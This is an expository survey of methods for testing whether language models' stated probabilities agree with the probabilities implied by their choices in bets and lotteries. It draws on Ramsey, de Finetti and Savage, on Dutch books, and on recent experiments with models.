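# Testing whether language models' stated probabilities match their choices in gambles

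## Stated probabilities, gambles and what their comparison tests

When someone asks a large language model how likely an event is, such as rain tomorrow or a correct diagnosis, the number it gives is its stated probability. The model can also choose between gambles whose payoffs depend on the event, and the probability its choices imply is its revealed probability. Economists and psychologists have tried for decades to elicit people's probabilities, and they often judge a method by how well its numbers predict what people then do, as Yamin, Tang and colleagues recount in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026). Researchers now run the same kind of check on language models.

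### One refused bet

Suppose a model reads a patient's profile and puts the probability of chronic kidney disease at 60%. In a fresh conversation, it reads the same profile and is offered a bet that wins two points if the patient has the disease and loses one point if not. The model declines, which leaves its score unchanged. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, use this as their example of apparent incoherence. They offered nine models bets of this form for each of 500 patient profiles.

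On the model's own number the bet is a good one. Its expected value, the average of the payoffs weighted by their probabilities, is

$$0.6 \times 2 + 0.4 \times (-1) = +0.8 \text{ points.}$$

More generally, a bet that wins $r$ points or loses one has a positive expected value whenever the probability of the event exceeds $1/(r+1)$, which is one third for $r = 2$. Declining the bet at $r = 2$ therefore implies a revealed probability of at most one third, provided the agent cares only about expected points. To get an exact figure, one finds the odds at which the agent is just willing to bet. *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024) gives the standard illustration, in which someone who believes a claim to degree 0.6 will accept a bet that wins 4 euros or loses 6, because $0.6 \times 4$ equals $0.4 \times 6$.

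One refusal doesn't establish that the model's stated 60% is unconnected to its decision, since a model that bases its choices on 60% could also refuse. The model may, however, have produced a plausible figure for one prompt and an unrelated but plausible decision for another. Yamin and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning could lead a model to state distorted probabilities while something else governs its decisions.

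It could be risk-averse. In the standard theory agents maximize expected utility: every payoff $x$ has a value $u(x)$ to the agent, and the agent weights those values, instead of the points themselves, by their probabilities. It accepts the bet when

$$0.6\,u(2) + 0.4\,u(-1) > u(0).$$

A risk-averse agent prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same expected value, which happens when $u$ rises more slowly as payoffs grow. With $u(0) = 0$ and $u(-1) = -1$, the agent refuses the gamble only if $u(2) < 2/3$, meaning that a gain of two points matters less than two thirds as much as a loss of one. That is a lot of risk aversion for a small stake. An agent with logarithmic utility, a common textbook choice, would refuse only if its total capital were below about 1.34 points, so that the one point at risk was more than about three quarters of its capital.

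It is unclear how much a language model values a point. Yamin and colleagues note that studies of people can usually assume that more money is better, but that it is hard to justify assuming a specific utility function for a model, or assuming that a simulated payment motivates it. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by specifying the utility function in the prompt. In its warm-up task, a market priced heads on a fair coin at 25%, and the model had $100 to bet. With linear utility (no risk aversion), the best bet is all $100 on heads. With logarithmic utility, it is a third of the capital. GPT-4o and two Gemini 2.5 models placed the best bet in every version, while the much smaller Gemma 2 9B bet on the wrong side in two of the four. So some models could adjust for risk on request two model generations ago, at least when the prompt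 made the probability clear.

A lottery is a gamble whose chance of winning is given as a number, such as a bet on a fair coin. The kidney bet comes with no such number, and some agents avoid bets for that reason alone, which economists call ambiguity aversion. Offering the model a lottery with a 60% chance of winning and the same payoffs helps distinguish this from risk aversion. If the model accepts the lottery but still refuses the kidney bet, risk aversion does not explain the refusal. Either the model refused because the probability was missing, or it was not using 60% as its probability of winning the kidney bet.

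The prompt's wording may also have affected the choice. Smolin and Wilder wrote the same decision in three ways: screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 33.3%; screen, given that a missed case is twice as bad as a needless test; accept or decline a bet at 2:1. Someone who maximizes expected value would choose the same way each time, but the weaker models often required a higher probability before acting when the prompt described a bet. The effect largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models they plot. They add that risk aversion could make it rational to behave differently when betting, so even this comparison doesn't cleanly separate the explanations. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) found a more basic problem with wording. Asked for fair betting odds on its own answers, GPT-4o gave 1:1 for 81% of them under the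 shortest prompt, which taken literally means 50% confidence. The paper concluded that the model had misunderstood the question. Smolin and Wilder's prompts avoid this problem by stating the gain and the loss in points.

### Token probabilities and calibration

A stated probability is different from the probability a model assigns to its next token, though the two are easy to confuse. A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes how likely every possible token is to come next in the text. A model that puts 90% on "Yes" after a question about rain will answer yes in about nine conversations out of ten, but may still state 60% when asked how likely rain is. These two figures are consistent, since a person who thinks rain is 60% likely would say yes every time if they had to answer yes or no.

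The two can come apart even when the tokens in question are digits. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reads a confidence from the probabilities $P(d)$ that the model gives to each digit $d$ directly after "0.", using the midpoint of each tenth:

$$c = \sum_{d=0}^{9} P(d)\left(\frac{d}{10} + 0.05\right).$$

If a model puts 0.6 on the digit 6 and 0.4 on the digit 2, then $c = 0.6 \times 0.65 + 0.4 \times 0.25 = 0.49$. Readers would never see that number, because the model would state a number in the sixties in most conversations and one in the twenties in the rest. Which kind of confidence is more accurate remains disputed, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the result can depend on the measure used, even for identical answers. There is a practical reason to prefer the stated number for the comparison with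 bets, because users and downstream software receive only the text, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026).

The paper is about calibration, which is agreement between stated confidence and observed frequency. For example, when a calibrated model gives claims a 70% probability, 70% of them turn out to be true. Agreement between a model's stated probabilities and its choices in gambles is a separate property, and a model can have either without the other.

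A model that states 60% for each of 100 events, of which 60 occur, is perfectly calibrated on them. If it declines the 2:1 bet every time, it passes up $60 \times 2 - 40 = 80$ points, and for an agent that maximizes expected points, those refusals contradict its stated probability. A second model states 60% for each of 100 events, of which only 25 occur. It accepts every 2:1 bet and loses 25 points overall. It also declines bets that win half a point or lose one, which have positive expected value only above a probability of 66.7%. This model bets as someone who believed 60% would, even though its stated probability is badly wrong.

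Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, use this distinction to measure models' losses. They give models tables of past cases that determine the correct probability, then ask for a probability and for decisions under stated costs. Belief loss is what a decision-maker would lose by choosing the best action for the model's stated probability when that probability is wrong. The optimization residual is the further loss (occasionally a gain) when the model's decisions differ from those its stated probability implies. In the example above, the calibrated model's loss of 0.8 points per bet is all optimization residual, and the miscalibrated model's loss of 0.25 points per bet is all belief loss.

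Language models show signs of both faulty decisions and overconfidence. On the simplest tables, GPT-5.5 lost nothing when it could reason at medium effort before answering, but had large residuals when it could not. Even when Sun and colleagues gave it the probability, GPT-5.5 without reasoning chose the matching action only 87 to 90% of the time, which suggests trouble with the decision itself. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found overconfidence in every model whose predictions of its own success it tested. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) had four non-reasoning models answer a question, report a confidence, and then either commit the answer to a user or abstain. The reported confidence tracked whether the models committed more closely than whether they were right.

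It is less clear whether calibration and consistency tend to go together. Pal and colleagues correlated the two across models in eight combinations of task and method. The correlations averaged 0.17 and ranged from −0.46 to 0.69. These results are enough to say that good calibration does not guarantee consistent action, but each correlation covers at most seven models, too few to conclude that the two are unrelated.

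### Separate conversations and repeated draws

A model's context window is the text it has in view as it writes, including the conversation so far. If its own "60%" is still there when the bet arrives, the model can work out its answer from that number. Sun and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with and without its reported probability in view. Keeping the probability in view reduced the total loss and left belief loss unchanged, so the gain came entirely from the step between number and action. Agreement within one conversation thus shows mostly that a model can apply a number it has already written down. To find out whether the same estimate lies behind both answers, experimenters ask for the statement and the choice in separate context windows. Models are easier to test this way than people because a fresh window carries nothing over, whereas asking a person for a probability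 can alter what the person does next, as Yamin and colleagues note.

Using a fresh context window for each conversation also lets researchers repeat the same offer. Models usually draw each token at random according to its probability, so a model may accept an offer in one conversation and refuse it in the next. If it accepts in 12 conversations out of 40, its choice share is 30%, with a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The choice share measures how firmly the model takes one side of a particular offer, not the probability of the event. A share near one half suggests that the model is close to indifferent. Smolin and Wilder therefore place a model's decision threshold at the degree of belief where it is as likely to accept as to refuse.

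Asking a model the same question repeatedly is expensive. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) judged it infeasible at the scale of its experiments and asked models to write out a whole distribution instead. Another option, where token probabilities are accessible, is to use a measure computed from them, which *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) proves converges on the average of repeated choices, with less noise. This measure is less helpful when a model reasons before it chooses, because the final token then depends on the particular reasoning the model generated. Smolin and Wilder found that, for Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, about half of the variation in stated probabilities for a single case came from differences in the preceding reasoning text.

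Stated probabilities also vary. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), repeated answers to the same question typically differed by 0.09 to 0.11, and adding a description of costs to the prompt moved them by 0.11 to 0.22. A model that states 60% once could easily state 50% or 70% the next time. That variation would be enough to explain why it refused a bet worth taking only above 55%, but not why it refused the 2:1 bet, where the stated probability would have to fall by 27 points.

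### When the model also acts

Someone who only reads a model's forecasts needs them to be calibrated and can ignore how the model would bet, but the model's choices matter once it acts. A doctor who reads "60%" from a medical agent will form expectations about what the agent will do next, and calibration doesn't make those expectations correct. Yamin and colleagues describe an agent that fails to ask a patient follow-up questions. It may be overconfident about the diagnosis, or it may be treating questions as a burden on the patient. The remedies differ, and the stated probability helps to choose between them only if it matches the probability the agent acts on.

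*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) treats answering a question as a bet. Models gained one point for a correct answer, lost $\lambda$ points for a wrong one, and scored zero if they abstained. Answering therefore has an expected score at least as high as abstaining only when confidence is at least $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which is 91% for a penalty of 10. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, GPT-5-mini stated an average confidence of 67% under penalties of 10 or more. It kept answering, and its decisions to answer or abstain were consistent with its stated confidence only 26% of the time. When Wang and colleagues replaced those decisions with the threshold rule, applied to the model's stated confidence, its average score (adjusted for the size of the penalty) rose from −0.54 to −0.09.

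The stated number therefore held useful information that GPT-5-mini did not use in its decisions, even though the number was far too high. The model was both miscalibrated and inconsistent. It is also a small model from 2025. A year later, on Smolin and Wilder's decision problems, GPT-5.6 Terra came much closer to acting at the thresholds in its instructions.

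## When a set of bets reveals a single probability

Refusing a bet at 2:1 shows only that a model's revealed probability is at most one third, assuming the model cares about nothing but expected points. More bets can narrow the range and test whether any single probability fits the choices. The philosopher Frank Ramsey, the mathematician Bruno de Finetti and the statistician Leonard Savage each worked out a way to do this between 1926 and 1954. Their methods differ mainly in what they assume about the value of the prizes.

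### Ramsey's wagers and de Finetti's prices

In *Truth and probability*, Ramsey (1931) measured how strongly a person believes something by the bets the person will accept. In one of his examples, a traveller at a crossroads is unsure of the way and could walk over to someone and ask. Suppose the right road is worth 10 points more to the traveller than the wrong one, and the traveller would spend at most 3 points of effort to ask. Asking saves an expected loss of $10(1-p)$, where $p$ is the traveller's confidence that the road ahead is right, so $10(1-p) = 3$ and $p = 0.7$.

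Ramsey derived values like the 10 and the 3 from further choices, using an "ethically neutral" proposition, one whose truth doesn't matter to the agent in itself, such as that a coin lands heads. Suppose the agent prefers prize $a$ to prize $b$, but doesn't mind whether it gets $a$ on heads and $b$ on tails or the other way round. It then believes in heads to degree one half. If it is also indifferent between "$a$ on heads, $d$ on tails" and "$b$ on heads, $c$ on tails", then $u(a) + u(d) = u(b) + u(c)$, so the step from $b$ to $a$ is worth as much as the step from $d$ to $c$. Enough comparisons like this produce a scale of value, and the odds the agent accepts on any other proposition then give its degree of belief in that proposition.

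De Finetti (1992), working independently in Italy, treated a probability as a price in *Foresight*, which first appeared in French in 1937. The agent names a price for a contract that pays a fixed sum if an event happens, and an opponent then decides whether the agent must buy or sell the contract at that price. Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, compare this to one child cutting a cake and the other choosing a piece. An agent who thinks an event 25% likely should name $25 for a $100 contract. If he names $10, the opponent can make him sell the contract for $10 when he expects it to cost him $25. If he names $40, the opponent can make him buy it for more than he thinks it is worth.

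De Finetti's method is simpler than Ramsey's because it takes the value of money for granted. Pawitan and Lee point out that it works only if the agent has an exact price in mind, is as willing to sell as to buy at that price, and bets sums so small relative to its wealth that twice the money is worth twice as much to it. The last condition is hard to interpret for a language model, which has no wealth.

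### A guaranteed loss

An agent that prices several events must also keep the prices consistent with each other. Suppose it prices an event at 0.6 and the event's complement (the event not happening) at 0.5. An opponent who stakes 0.5 against each sells the agent half a contract on the event for 0.30 and half a contract on the complement for 0.25, collecting 0.55 in total. Only one of the two half-contracts pays out, and it pays 0.5, so the opponent gains 0.05 whether or not the event happens.

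A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss for one side. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) got these same two numbers from a real model in *From Prompts to Posteriors*. In separate conversations, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct assigned a 60% probability to a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election and a 50% probability to a non-Democrat winning.

De Finetti proved that a set of prices is safe from Dutch books exactly when it is coherent, meaning that it agrees with some probability distribution. If the prices match a distribution, every contract has an expected profit of zero under that distribution, so no combination of contracts can win in every outcome. The converse makes the theorem useful as a test, because it means that an opponent can make a Dutch book from any incoherence, even one that is hard to spot among many events.

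### Dutch books against language models

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use the size of the guaranteed profit to measure how incoherent a model's forecasts are. They treat the model's stated probabilities $p_i$ as prices and look for the stakes $b_i$ (negative for a bet against the event) that earn the most in the worst case:

$$\ell(p) = \max_{\sum_i |b_i| \le 1} \; \min_j \; \sum_i b_i \,(M_{ij} - p_i),$$

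where $M_{ij}$ is 1 if event $i$ happens in outcome $j$ and 0 otherwise. This is a linear program, a kind of optimization problem that computers solve quickly and exactly. Nobody needs to know how the events turned out, and nobody trades with the model.

The same number is also the smallest amount of adjustment we would have to allow in each stated probability to make the whole set coherent. With prices of 0.6 and 0.5, the nearest coherent pair is 0.55 and 0.45, so each price moves by 0.05, which equals the opponent's profit.

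Andrews and Sarkar showed models 60 days of a stock's returns without naming the stock, and asked about the next day's return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges, with boundaries at zero and at one standard deviation on either side. These ranges can be combined into 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain. They asked each question in a separate conversation. The sample had 100 stock-date pairs from late 2025, and 15 models gave 365,100 answers across all versions of the experiment.

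In one very incoherent set of answers, the model put 40% on a small fall, 38.33% on a small rise and 81.67% on one or the other. The parts add to 78.33%, so an opponent who buys a third of a contract on each part and sells a third of a contract on the whole earns 0.011 for certain. Most sets of answers were less incoherent. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, was the most coherent, allowing an opponent an average guaranteed profit of 0.0021. That is about 40 times what rounding could produce, but the model's 14 numbers were still typically within about 0.2 percentage points of a coherent set. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, with an average of 0.199, or about 20 percentage points. The models differed much less in accuracy, though the more coherent ones also tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.91).

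GPT-OSS-120B gave identical answers in all five repetitions 95% of the time, so its incoherence wasn't random noise. The prompt mattered more. A remark such as "my gut says the probability is around 70%" increased incoherence sharply, and irrelevant remarks could raise it tenfold. One possible explanation is that the remark pulls the answers for both an event and its complement towards 70%, so the two add to more than one. Naming the company or adding a news headline also made the answers less coherent. So did telling the model to count past returns in each range and then apply its judgement, although giving it the counts made the answers more coherent.

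Asking about all 14 events in one prompt nearly eliminated the incoherence. Asking about an event together with its complement reduced it, but pairing events with a looser logical connection increased it. GPT-OSS-120B could evidently give consistent answers when the prompt made clear which answers had to be consistent. These comparisons all come from one model answering one kind of question. Andrews and Sarkar chose that model as their main one partly because it looked unusually coherent in early trials.

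Filbry and colleagues tested three models on questions from ForecastBench, a collection of forecasting questions about politics, technology and the economy. They checked three requirements on ten scenarios each. Gemini 2.5 Pro, asked in separate conversations, violated all of them:

| Requirement | Questions | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization: an event and its complement add to one | China blockades or quarantines Taiwan before September 2026; it does not | 35%, 88% |
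| Monotonicity: an event is no likelier than one it implies | Nvidia's stock closes below \$150 on some day in 2026; below \$140 | 80%, 90% |
| Extensionality: two descriptions of one event get the same probability | At least 1,000 deaths in an India–Pakistan conflict before 2027; a death toll in "four figures" | 3%, 10% |

For almost every combination of model and requirement, more than half of the scenarios contained a violation. When the model could see its earlier answers in the same conversation, violations fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules of probability but have no persistent representation to keep their answers consistent across separate conversations.

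The high violation rates in separate conversations are less alarming than they look, because the test counts any deviation, however small. Models' answers to the same question often vary by several points, which alone would break many of these rules. At least one pair of events, Tesla removing Elon Musk as chief executive before 2027 and Musk still holding the post on 1 January 2027, is also not complementary. If he resigned, neither would happen, so a coherent forecaster could give them probabilities that add to less than one. The Taiwan answers, which add to 1.23, are much harder to explain away.

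Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) point out in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that even a clear violation could come from a model failing to report coherent beliefs accurately, so it doesn't show that the beliefs themselves are incoherent. Passing can also be weak evidence of coherence. The reasoning model they studied most closely stated confidences so near 100% that it rarely (in 4.9% of cases) gave a hard question more confidence than an easier question that the hard one depends on. When they measured confidence by how often 16 sampled answers agreed, this happened in 31% of cases.

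### Savage's preferences

De Finetti's prices give probabilities only if money has a fixed value. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had shown how to derive utilities from choices between lotteries with known probabilities. Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) derives both probabilities and utilities from preferences alone. These are preferences between acts, which assign a consequence to every possible state of the world. A bet on a horse race is an act whose states are the possible winners and whose consequences are the payoffs.

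Savage defined "more likely" through choice. An agent regards $A$ as more likely than $B$ if it would rather receive a prize if $A$ happens than the same prize if $B$ happens. This definition works only if the preference doesn't depend on the prize, so one of his postulates requires that someone who would rather receive \$100 if Horse A wins than if Horse B wins has the same preference when the prize is \$200.

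His best-known postulate is the sure-thing principle. If two acts have the same consequence in some states, the preference between them must not depend on what that shared consequence is. Savage introduced it with a businessman who would buy a property if he knew the Republican candidate would win the next election, and would also buy it if he knew the Democrat would win, and who therefore buys it. Pawitan and Lee find the example slightly off target, because it compares only two acts while the principle relates four. They use a race between three horses instead:

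| Bet | A wins | B wins | C wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f$ | \$100 | \$0 | \$0 |
| $g$ | \$0 | \$100 | \$0 |
| $f'$ | \$100 | \$0 | \$100 |
| $g'$ | \$0 | \$100 | \$100 |

Bets $f$ and $g$ pay the same if C wins, as do $f'$ and $g'$. An agent that prefers $f$ to $g$ must therefore prefer $f'$ to $g'$. Likewise, if A is more likely than B, then "A or C" must be more likely than "B or C", as adding probabilities requires. People often violate this principle when they bet on Ellsberg's urns, where some of the odds are unknown.

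To turn comparisons into numbers, Savage also assumed that the agent can divide the world into events as small as it likes. For example, ten flips of a fair coin give 1,024 equally likely sequences. If the agent would rather bet on rain than on any 614 of these sequences, but would rather bet on 615 of them than on rain, with the same prize for each bet, its probability of rain is between 0.5996 and 0.6006. More flips narrow the range further. Savage proved that preferences satisfying all seven of his postulates fit expected utility with exactly one probability distribution, and with a utility function that is unique apart from its zero point and unit.

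### What a finite set of choices can show

Savage's theorem is about preferences between all possible acts, which no experiment can collect. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) recommends testing models with theorems that identify exactly which finite sets of answers a rational agent could give. De Finetti's theorem does this for stated probabilities. For choices under uncertainty, Andrews uses a condition from Echenique and Saito (2015).

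The agent spends a budget on claims, each of which pays one point in a particular state. Suppose there are two states, rain and dry, and a model makes these purchases:

| Choice | Price of a rain claim | Price of a dry claim | Budget | Rain claims bought | Dry claims bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 100 | 120 | 70 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 50 | 35 | 60 |

In choice 1 the model buys more rain claims even though they cost more. An agent that maximizes expected utility buys each claim until a further point of spending is worth the same in both states:

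$$\frac{\mu(\text{rain})\,u'(120)}{0.6} = \frac{\mu(\text{dry})\,u'(70)}{0.4},$$

where $\mu$ is its probability and $u'$ is the value of one more point. If the agent is risk-averse or risk-neutral, an extra point is worth no more to it when it has 120 points than when it has 70. Rain must therefore be at least 1.5 times as likely as dry weather, so its probability is at least 60%. By the same reasoning, choice 2 implies that rain has a probability of at most 40%. No single probability fits both choices, whatever the exact shape of the utility function.

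Echenique and Saito's condition extends this to any number of states and choices. One lists pairs of payoffs in which the first, $x_{t_i}(s_i)$, is larger than the second, $x_{t'_i}(s'_i)$, where $t$ is the choice and $s$ the state. The list must be balanced, so that each state, and each choice, appears as often among the larger payoffs as among the smaller ones. The unknown probabilities and budget effects then cancel, leaving a condition on prices alone:

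$$\prod_i \frac{p_{t_i}(s_i)}{p_{t'_i}(s'_i)} \le 1.$$

In the example, the pairs are 120 and 70 from choice 1, and 60 and 35 from choice 2. The product is $1.5 \times 1.5 = 2.25$, so the choices fail the condition. Echenique and Saito proved that if choices satisfy the condition for every balanced list, they fit some probability distribution and some risk-averse or risk-neutral utility function.

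A set of choices that passes is usually consistent with a range of probabilities. If the model had switched to holding more dry claims only when rain claims cost 0.65 and dry claims 0.35, the two choices would have put its probability of rain between 60% and 65%. That range would contradict a stated probability of 30%, but it would be too wide to distinguish 61% from 64%.

Since one careless purchase can make a set of choices fail the test, Andrews also proposes a measure of how badly the choices fail. Under this measure, one payoff counts as larger than another only if it is still larger after being multiplied by a factor $e$, which is lowered from 1 until the violation disappears. In the example this happens at $e = 70/120 \approx 0.58$, so the penalty is $1 - e \approx 0.42$. As of August 2026, Andrews knew of no one who had applied a test of this kind to language models' choices.

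### When the prize is worth more in some states

All of these methods have difficulty if the value of a prize depends on the event being bet on. Formenti (2026) explains in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* that a person's willingness to bet reflects both their beliefs and how much they want the prize. Pawitan and Lee give the example of health insurance, since money can be worth more or less to someone who is ill.

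Imagine that a model puts the probability of a dam failing at 20%, and that points are worth half as much to it if the dam fails, because it then cares more about other things. It is asked to price a contract that pays one point on failure. At its fair price $q$, the possible gain and loss balance:

$$0.2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times (1-q) = 0.8 \times 1 \times q,$$

which gives $q = 1/9$, or about 11%. In general, the odds at which an agent bets are the odds it believes in, multiplied by the value of a point if the event happens relative to its value if it doesn't. If points were worth twice as much after a failure, perhaps because they paid for repairs, the same 20% belief would produce a price of 33%.

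Checking the model's other prices won't reveal the problem. It would price a contract on the dam holding at 8/9, so its prices add to one and there is no Dutch book. If the event multiplies the value of every prize by a constant, the model's preferences can also satisfy all of Savage's postulates. By his theorem, they would then imply a unique probability of 11%, which isn't the model's actual probability. That probability is unique only if we assume that utility doesn't vary with the state.

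A model might also avoid the bet because it dislikes profiting from a disaster, which is a different problem and easier to detect. Such a model might offer 11% for the contract on failure and 80% for the contract on the dam holding. These offers add up to 91% instead of 100%, which would show that something other than belief and the value of points was affecting them.

Ramsey solved this by starting with events the agent doesn't care about. Experimenters can similarly ask about an unnamed stock or the last digit of a temperature reading, but this approach doesn't help with diagnoses and disasters, where the model's confidence often matters most. They can instead specify the value of each outcome in the prompt, as Pal and colleagues did with utility functions. A mismatch between the model's stated probabilities and its choices may then mean that it didn't adopt those values.

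A third option is to measure the effect directly. Suppose the experimenter announces that the dam has a 20% chance of failing and the model still prices the contract at 11%. The announced probability can't explain the low price, which implies that points are worth half as much to the model if the dam fails as if it holds. The experimenter can then use this ratio to correct the model's price for a similar dam whose chance of failure hasn't been announced. This method assumes that the model accepts the announced figure and values points the same way in both cases, but it has the advantage of using the event in question.

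Echenique and Saito also have a version of their condition that drops state-independent utility and allows a separate utility function for each state. The rain purchases above satisfy it. However, the choices then no longer identify a probability, because one can always double the probability of a state and halve the utilities in it without changing the choices they imply. Yamin and colleagues test stated probabilities without assuming anything about the model's preferences, for instance by checking that its forecasts after seeing more information average out to its earlier forecast.

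### Coherent answers that disagree

Even if prizes have the same value in every state, a model can state coherent probabilities and make coherent choices without basing its choices on those probabilities. Suppose it states a 60% chance of rain and a 40% chance of dry weather, which add to one. When rain claims cost 0.4 and dry claims cost 0.6, it buys more dry claims than rain claims, and its other purchases also fit a 30% chance of rain. Its choices pass Echenique and Saito's test, but a risk-averse or risk-neutral agent that believed rain was 60% likely would not make them.

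Andrews makes the same point in recommending tests of choices alongside tests of stated probabilities, but a model can pass both even if its choices don't match its stated probabilities. Checking whether they match requires fixing $\mu$ at the stated probabilities and testing whether any utility function explains the purchases. This is stricter than allowing $\mu$ to be any probability, and the model in this example fails the test.

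Incoherent stated probabilities, however, must disagree somewhat with coherent choices. If bets reveal a single probability distribution, at least one stated probability must differ from it by $\ell(p)$ or more, because $\ell(p)$ is the distance to the nearest coherent set. Whatever a coherent bettor believes, at least one of Qwen2.5's 60% and 50% must differ from it by 5 points or more. For Mistral Small 3.2's stock forecasts, this minimum averages about 20 points. For GPT-OSS-120B it is about 0.2 points, so if that model were equally coherent about kidney disease, incoherence would explain almost none of the 27-point gap between stating 60% and refusing a bet at 2:1.

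## Finding a model's probability by matching a bet with a known lottery

Savage's comparison of rain with sequences of coin flips leads to a practical test. The experimenter offers a choice between a bet on an event and a lottery with the same prize, whose chance of winning, $q$, is stated in the prompt. The event's matching probability is the value of $q$ at which the agent is indifferent between the bet and the lottery.

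A bet on the patient whose risk of kidney disease the model put at 60% could pay \$100 if the patient has the disease and nothing otherwise. In a fresh conversation, the model reads the profile and chooses between this bet and a lottery with a 30% chance of paying \$100. Suppose it chooses the bet, but chooses the lottery when the experimenter raises the lottery's chance to 80% in another conversation. Its matching probability then lies between 30% and 80%, and further offers narrow the range. A model that acts on its stated probability should switch from the bet to the lottery when the lottery's chance reaches about 60%.

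### Why the value of money cancels

An agent that maximizes expected utility and gives the event a probability $p$ is indifferent when

$$p\,u(100) + (1-p)\,u(0) = q\,u(100) + (1-q)\,u(0).$$

Rearranging gives $(p-q)\,(u(100)-u(0)) = 0$. The agent prefers \$100 to nothing, so $u(100)-u(0)$ isn't zero, and $q$ must equal $p$. The experimenter doesn't need to know $u$ or how risk-averse the agent is.

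The result also holds for an agent that distorts probabilities, for example by giving small chances too much weight. If the agent gives a probability $p$ a weight $w(p)$ that rises with $p$, it is indifferent when $w(p) = w(q)$, which again means $p = q$. The result requires the agent to apply the same $w$ to probabilities it judges for itself and to chances stated in the prompt.

Matching does not correct the error in the dam example, where a model put the chance of failure at 20% but valued points half as much after a failure. A bet on failure is worth $0.2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 0.1$ to the model. The lottery pays with probability $q$ whether or not the dam fails, so it is worth $q\,(0.2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 0.8 \times 1) = 0.9q$. The model is indifferent at $q = 1/9$, or about 11%, the same probability its price implied.

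### Asking for a price instead

Asking what a bet is worth to an agent is quicker than matching it with a lottery, but can give the wrong probability. The sure amount that an agent finds exactly as good as a gamble is its certainty equivalent. For an agent with utility $u(x) = \sqrt{x}$, an even chance of \$100 has an expected utility of $0.5 \times \sqrt{100} = 5$, which is also the utility of \$25. The certainty equivalent is therefore \$25, and dividing it by the \$100 prize gives an inferred probability of 25%. A bet against the event is also worth \$25 to the agent, so the two inferred probabilities add to 50%, even though the agent's beliefs are coherent. Matching each bet with a lottery gives 50% for both.

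Choices between a sure amount and a larger uncertain one have the same weakness. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) uses decision problems that offer either a certain 100 or $100/p^*$ if an event occurs. With $p^* = 0.25$, the uncertain amount is 400. An agent with linear utility takes it when the event is more than 25% likely. An agent with square-root utility takes it only when the event is more than 50% likely, because 400 is worth only twice as much to it as 100.

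Reported prices may also contain less information than choices. In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) asked Gemma 2 9B for its certainty equivalents of gambles over \$0, \$50 and \$100. The answers showed its preferences in less detail than a sequence of 3,000 choices between pairs of such gambles did.

### Locating indifference when choices vary

The experimenter looks for the $q$ at which the model takes the lottery in half of the conversations. Suppose the kidney bet produces these invented results, with 40 fresh conversations for each offer:

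| Lottery's chance of winning | Times the model chose the lottery | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 7.5% |
| 37.5% | 10 | 25% |
| 43.75% | 18 | 45% |
| 50% | 27 | 67.5% |
| 62.5% | 36 | 90% |
| 75% | 39 | 97.5% |

Bisection halves the range at every step. The experimenter starts with a 50% lottery, which the model usually takes over the bet, so the matching probability should be below 50%. At 25% the model usually takes the bet, so the next offer is 37.5%. The model still usually takes the bet there and at 43.75%, which leaves a range of 43.75% to 50%.

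The last step is unreliable. A share of 45% from 40 conversations has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so the model might actually have a slight preference for the lottery when its chance of winning is 43.75%. Bisection discards half the remaining range at each step and can't correct a mistake later, so it needs more conversations as the shares approach one half.

Fitting a curve uses all the offers at once, including the two that the search never reached. A common choice is the logistic curve,

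$$P(\text{lottery}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(q-m)/s}},$$

where $m$ is the matching probability and $s$ measures how gradually the model switches. The values that make the six results most likely are $m = 45.2\%$ and $s = 7.8$ percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.3 points for $m$. The share rises from a quarter to three quarters as $q$ increases by about 17 points. If the model's stated probability averages 60% over repeated conversations, sampling noise in its choices can't explain the difference of 15 points.

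The curve assumes that the model almost always takes the bet when $q$ is very low and the lottery when $q$ is very high. If the model sometimes ignores the offer when choosing, this assumption fails and the fitted $m$ may shift. A habit of choosing whichever option comes first would also move the midpoint, so the experimenter should vary the order of the options. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) reports a game in which one model's rate of choosing the first option reached 82%.

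### Asking for the switch point

The example takes 240 conversations to measure one probability. Economists usually ask people for the switch point directly, and choose a payment rule that makes an honest answer the best one. The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism, from 1964, does this for prices. In the version in *Eliciting Informed Preferences* (2025), a buyer reports a value, and the experimenter then draws a price at random. If the reported value is at least the drawn price, the buyer gets the product and pays that price. Overstating the value can only add purchases at prices above what the product is worth to the buyer, and understating it can only lose purchases at prices below that.

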